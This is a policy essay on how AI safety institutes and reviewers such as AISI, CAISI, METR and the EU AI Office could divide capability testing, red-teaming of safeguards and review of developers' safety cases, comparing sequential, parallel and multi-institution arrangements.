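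State-of-the-art assessment is one of the best ways to estimate, before a test, how likely a model is to succeed. After GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, testers had good reason to expect that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, would too. If it had failed, a mistake in the set-up would have been a more likely explanation than a loss of ability.

As models improve, tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability become less informative, and evidence about safeguards becomes more valuable. If a model can probably carry out an attack, the developer learns more by testing whether its filters would stop a criminal than by trying again to show that the model can't do it.

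This doesn't apply equally to every danger. A model can be excellent at hacking and still give a novice little practical help in a laboratory, so a body could move its hacking experts towards safeguards while its biologists continued to test capabilities. Positive results also remain valuable. With the same invented test, a positive result raises a probability of 20 per cent to about 78 per cent, enough to justify a closer look.

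### Why reviewers still need testers

A body that replaced its testers with reviewers of safety cases would soon be unable to check those cases. If a developer claims that its filters withstand 100 hours of expert attack, a reviewer can read how the company tested them but won't know whether its experts were skilled. Independent testers have to attack the filters themselves. In May 2026, The Indian Express reported that AISI's red team had needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

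Research experience also helps reviewers judge claims that nobody can test by attacking a product. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the risks of AI systems automating AI research, relying partly on a survey of how its own staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample, its questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR also knew from its own earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys, whereas a reviewer without that experience might have accepted the results.

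METR still had to rely on Anthropic for much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument depends substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring. Skill in testing helps a reviewer spot a weak claim, but the reviewer needs access to a company's internal material to find out whether the company has left something out.

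The case for safeguards is therefore a reason to reassign testers rather than dismiss them. They would spend less time trying to prove that a strong model is incapable and more time attacking the filters and monitoring its developer relies on.

### Doing the jobs in sequence

An evaluation body could ration specialists' time by basing the work it does on each model on that model's capabilities. Every new model would take a quick set of automated tests. A model that performed poorly would need only an inability argument, such as the one in AISI's template. Experts would test any model near or above a risk threshold, and a review of its safeguards would follow. AISI's 2024 plan already arranges its tests this way.

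Testing in sequence avoids long reviews of harmless models, but it relies on the weakest test to select models for further review. AISI acknowledged that its lighter tests might miss a capability that closer work would find. If the quick test performed like the invented one, six dangerous models among the 100 weaker ones and 24 dangerous models among the 100 stronger ones would not get a safeguards review. Testers could reduce these numbers by lowering the score that triggers a review, but they would then review more harmless models.

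The savings also shrink as models improve. In the weaker group, 18 models would need a full review, including four false alarms, compared with 57 in the stronger group. A body that staffed its review team for the weaker group would need about three times as many reviewers for the stronger one.

Time is also limited. Two weeks of automated tests, two weeks with specialists, four weeks of expert probing and a four-week safeguards review add up to 12 weeks, and few developers would voluntarily wait that long. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of Anthropic's latest model, which would cover only half the sequence.

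### Running parallel teams

Separate teams can work on the same model at once, so the whole job takes only as long as its slowest part. One team can measure the model's full ability with the safeguards off while another attacks the version customers will use. The AI Security Institute is partly organised this way. In October 2026 its *Current openings* grouped jobs in hacking and in chemistry and biology under "Risks", and jobs in alignment and red teaming under "Solutions".

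Parallel teams also protect work that is never urgent. A team responsible only for trends could keep its series going during a busy month.

Working on all three priorities in parallel leaves each team with less expertise. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and can perhaps manage this. If CAISI divided 30 people equally between three teams, each would have ten to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and every major developer. The body also has to prepare a full safeguards review before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous enough to need one. And the teams have to talk to each other, since a new way of eliciting hacking ability could undermine the argument that another team is reviewing.

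### Dividing the jobs between institutions

A government could instead keep the classified capability tests, use trend measurements from research groups such as METR and Epoch AI, and leave most document reviews to embedded evaluators or auditors. Illinois's audit law and the White House Accord move the United States in this direction. The British proposal for a separate regulator would divide the work differently, by giving the decision to a body other than the tester.

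This arrangement lets each institution do what it is best placed to do, and an inexpensive government team can concentrate on work that nobody else can do. Losing access to one institution also needn't stop all the work. In October 2026, METR was gaining access at Anthropic while British officials were still negotiating theirs. AISI could read whatever METR published.

This can go wrong when one institution hands results to another. The American centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it in June, but the test results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. Auditors lack the government's classified findings, and government testers may lack the company records that would explain a strange result. Sharing both would solve the problem, but the law and the companies would have to allow it.

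Britain, the United States and the EU all depend on developers to do most of the testing, and struggle to find independent people who can check it. Britain has the largest testing team but can't compel access. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading companies but has a very small civilian testing centre. The EU can demand access, but in 2025 the experts behind its code thought the AI Office had too few staff to use such powers well.

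These differences affect which arrangement each could adopt now. Britain could run parallel teams because it has enough specialists, provided developers keep cooperating. CAISSI is too small for that and would have to concentrate on classified tests while others reviewed company documents. The AI Office could review reports first and then test the models with the most worrying ones, because developers must already report on every model with systemic risk. It would also need to test a random sample of models with reassuring reports, to find out how often those reports were wrong.
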